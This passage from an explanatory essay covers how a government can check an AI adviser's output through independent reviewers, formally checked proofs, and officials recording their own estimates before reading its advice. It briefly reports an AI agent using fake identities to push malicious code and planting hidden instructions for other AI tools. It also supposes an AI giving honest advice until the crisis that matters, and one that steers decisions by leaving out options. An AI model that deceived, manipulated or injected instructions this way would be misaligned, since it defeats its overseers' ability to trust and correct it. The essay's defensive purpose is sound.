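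A second reader may catch a mistake or resist an argument that convinced the first. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, after the maintainer incident, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. Extra readers help most with code and designs, where one of them may know of a weakness the others missed. They help less with persuasive advice if they all read the same text, because the same argument may work on everyone. To reduce this risk, the host can give one team the evidence without the AI's answer and ask it to reach its own conclusion. That team should not share a chief or a theory with the team that handles the AI.

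Using another AI as the second reader would save time, but a copy of the same model may make the same mistakes, and any model that reads the answer can be manipulated by it. During the British tests, an agent planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools.

Where possible, the host should ask for answers in a form it can verify without relying on the AI. Similarly, AISI (2026) thinks test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

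### A proof and a crisis

Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work. Checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication, whether they came from a friend, an enemy or a machine. A formal mathematical proof can also be checked easily, whoever wrote it. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called a proof checker can confirm that it does.

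A host might ask its AI to prove that a new system for exchanging encryption keys never reveals a key under certain assumptions. The AI could send a proof of several thousand lines, and the host could run it through a checker on an isolated machine without anyone reading it. The checker would reject a proof with a missing step, however convincing the surrounding explanation was.

The weak point is the statement that the AI has to prove. If the AI writes that statement, it could include an assumption that no real network satisfies, which would make the proof correct but useless. The host's own mathematicians need to write the statement and its assumptions, and check that the proof adds no others. They also need to trust the proof checker, and should get it from a source other than the AI. This work is demanding, but there is much less of it than in finding the proof.

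Suppose a neighbouring state has moved troops to the border, and the host asks the AI whether to mobilise. The AI advises a partial mobilisation because it thinks the neighbour will probably back down. No program can check that advice, and later events may not show whether it was right. If the neighbour attacks after the host mobilises, nobody can be sure whether the mobilisation provoked the attack or prevented a larger one.

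A track record would not help the host much. The host would need to see about 40 comparable yes-or-no predictions to have a good chance of distinguishing an adviser who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. Few governments face 40 comparable crises, and an AI that meant to mislead the host could give honest advice until the crisis that mattered.

The host can still use the AI for parts of the problem. It can check the reported troop positions against its own photographs, and its staff can rework a calculation of how long a division needs to travel 300 kilometres. But it cannot check the prediction that the neighbour will back down, and most of the advice depends on that prediction. The AI could also steer the decision without making any false statements, by describing three options in detail and leaving out a fourth.

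Before reading the AI's advice, the host's officials could write down their own options and their own estimate of what the neighbour will do. If they later changed their minds, they would have to identify the fact or argument that changed them, and someone who had not read the advice could examine it. This would expose some of the AI's influence, but it would not show whether the new judgement was better. The procedure would also take time, so a government with only a few hours to decide would be tempted to skip it.
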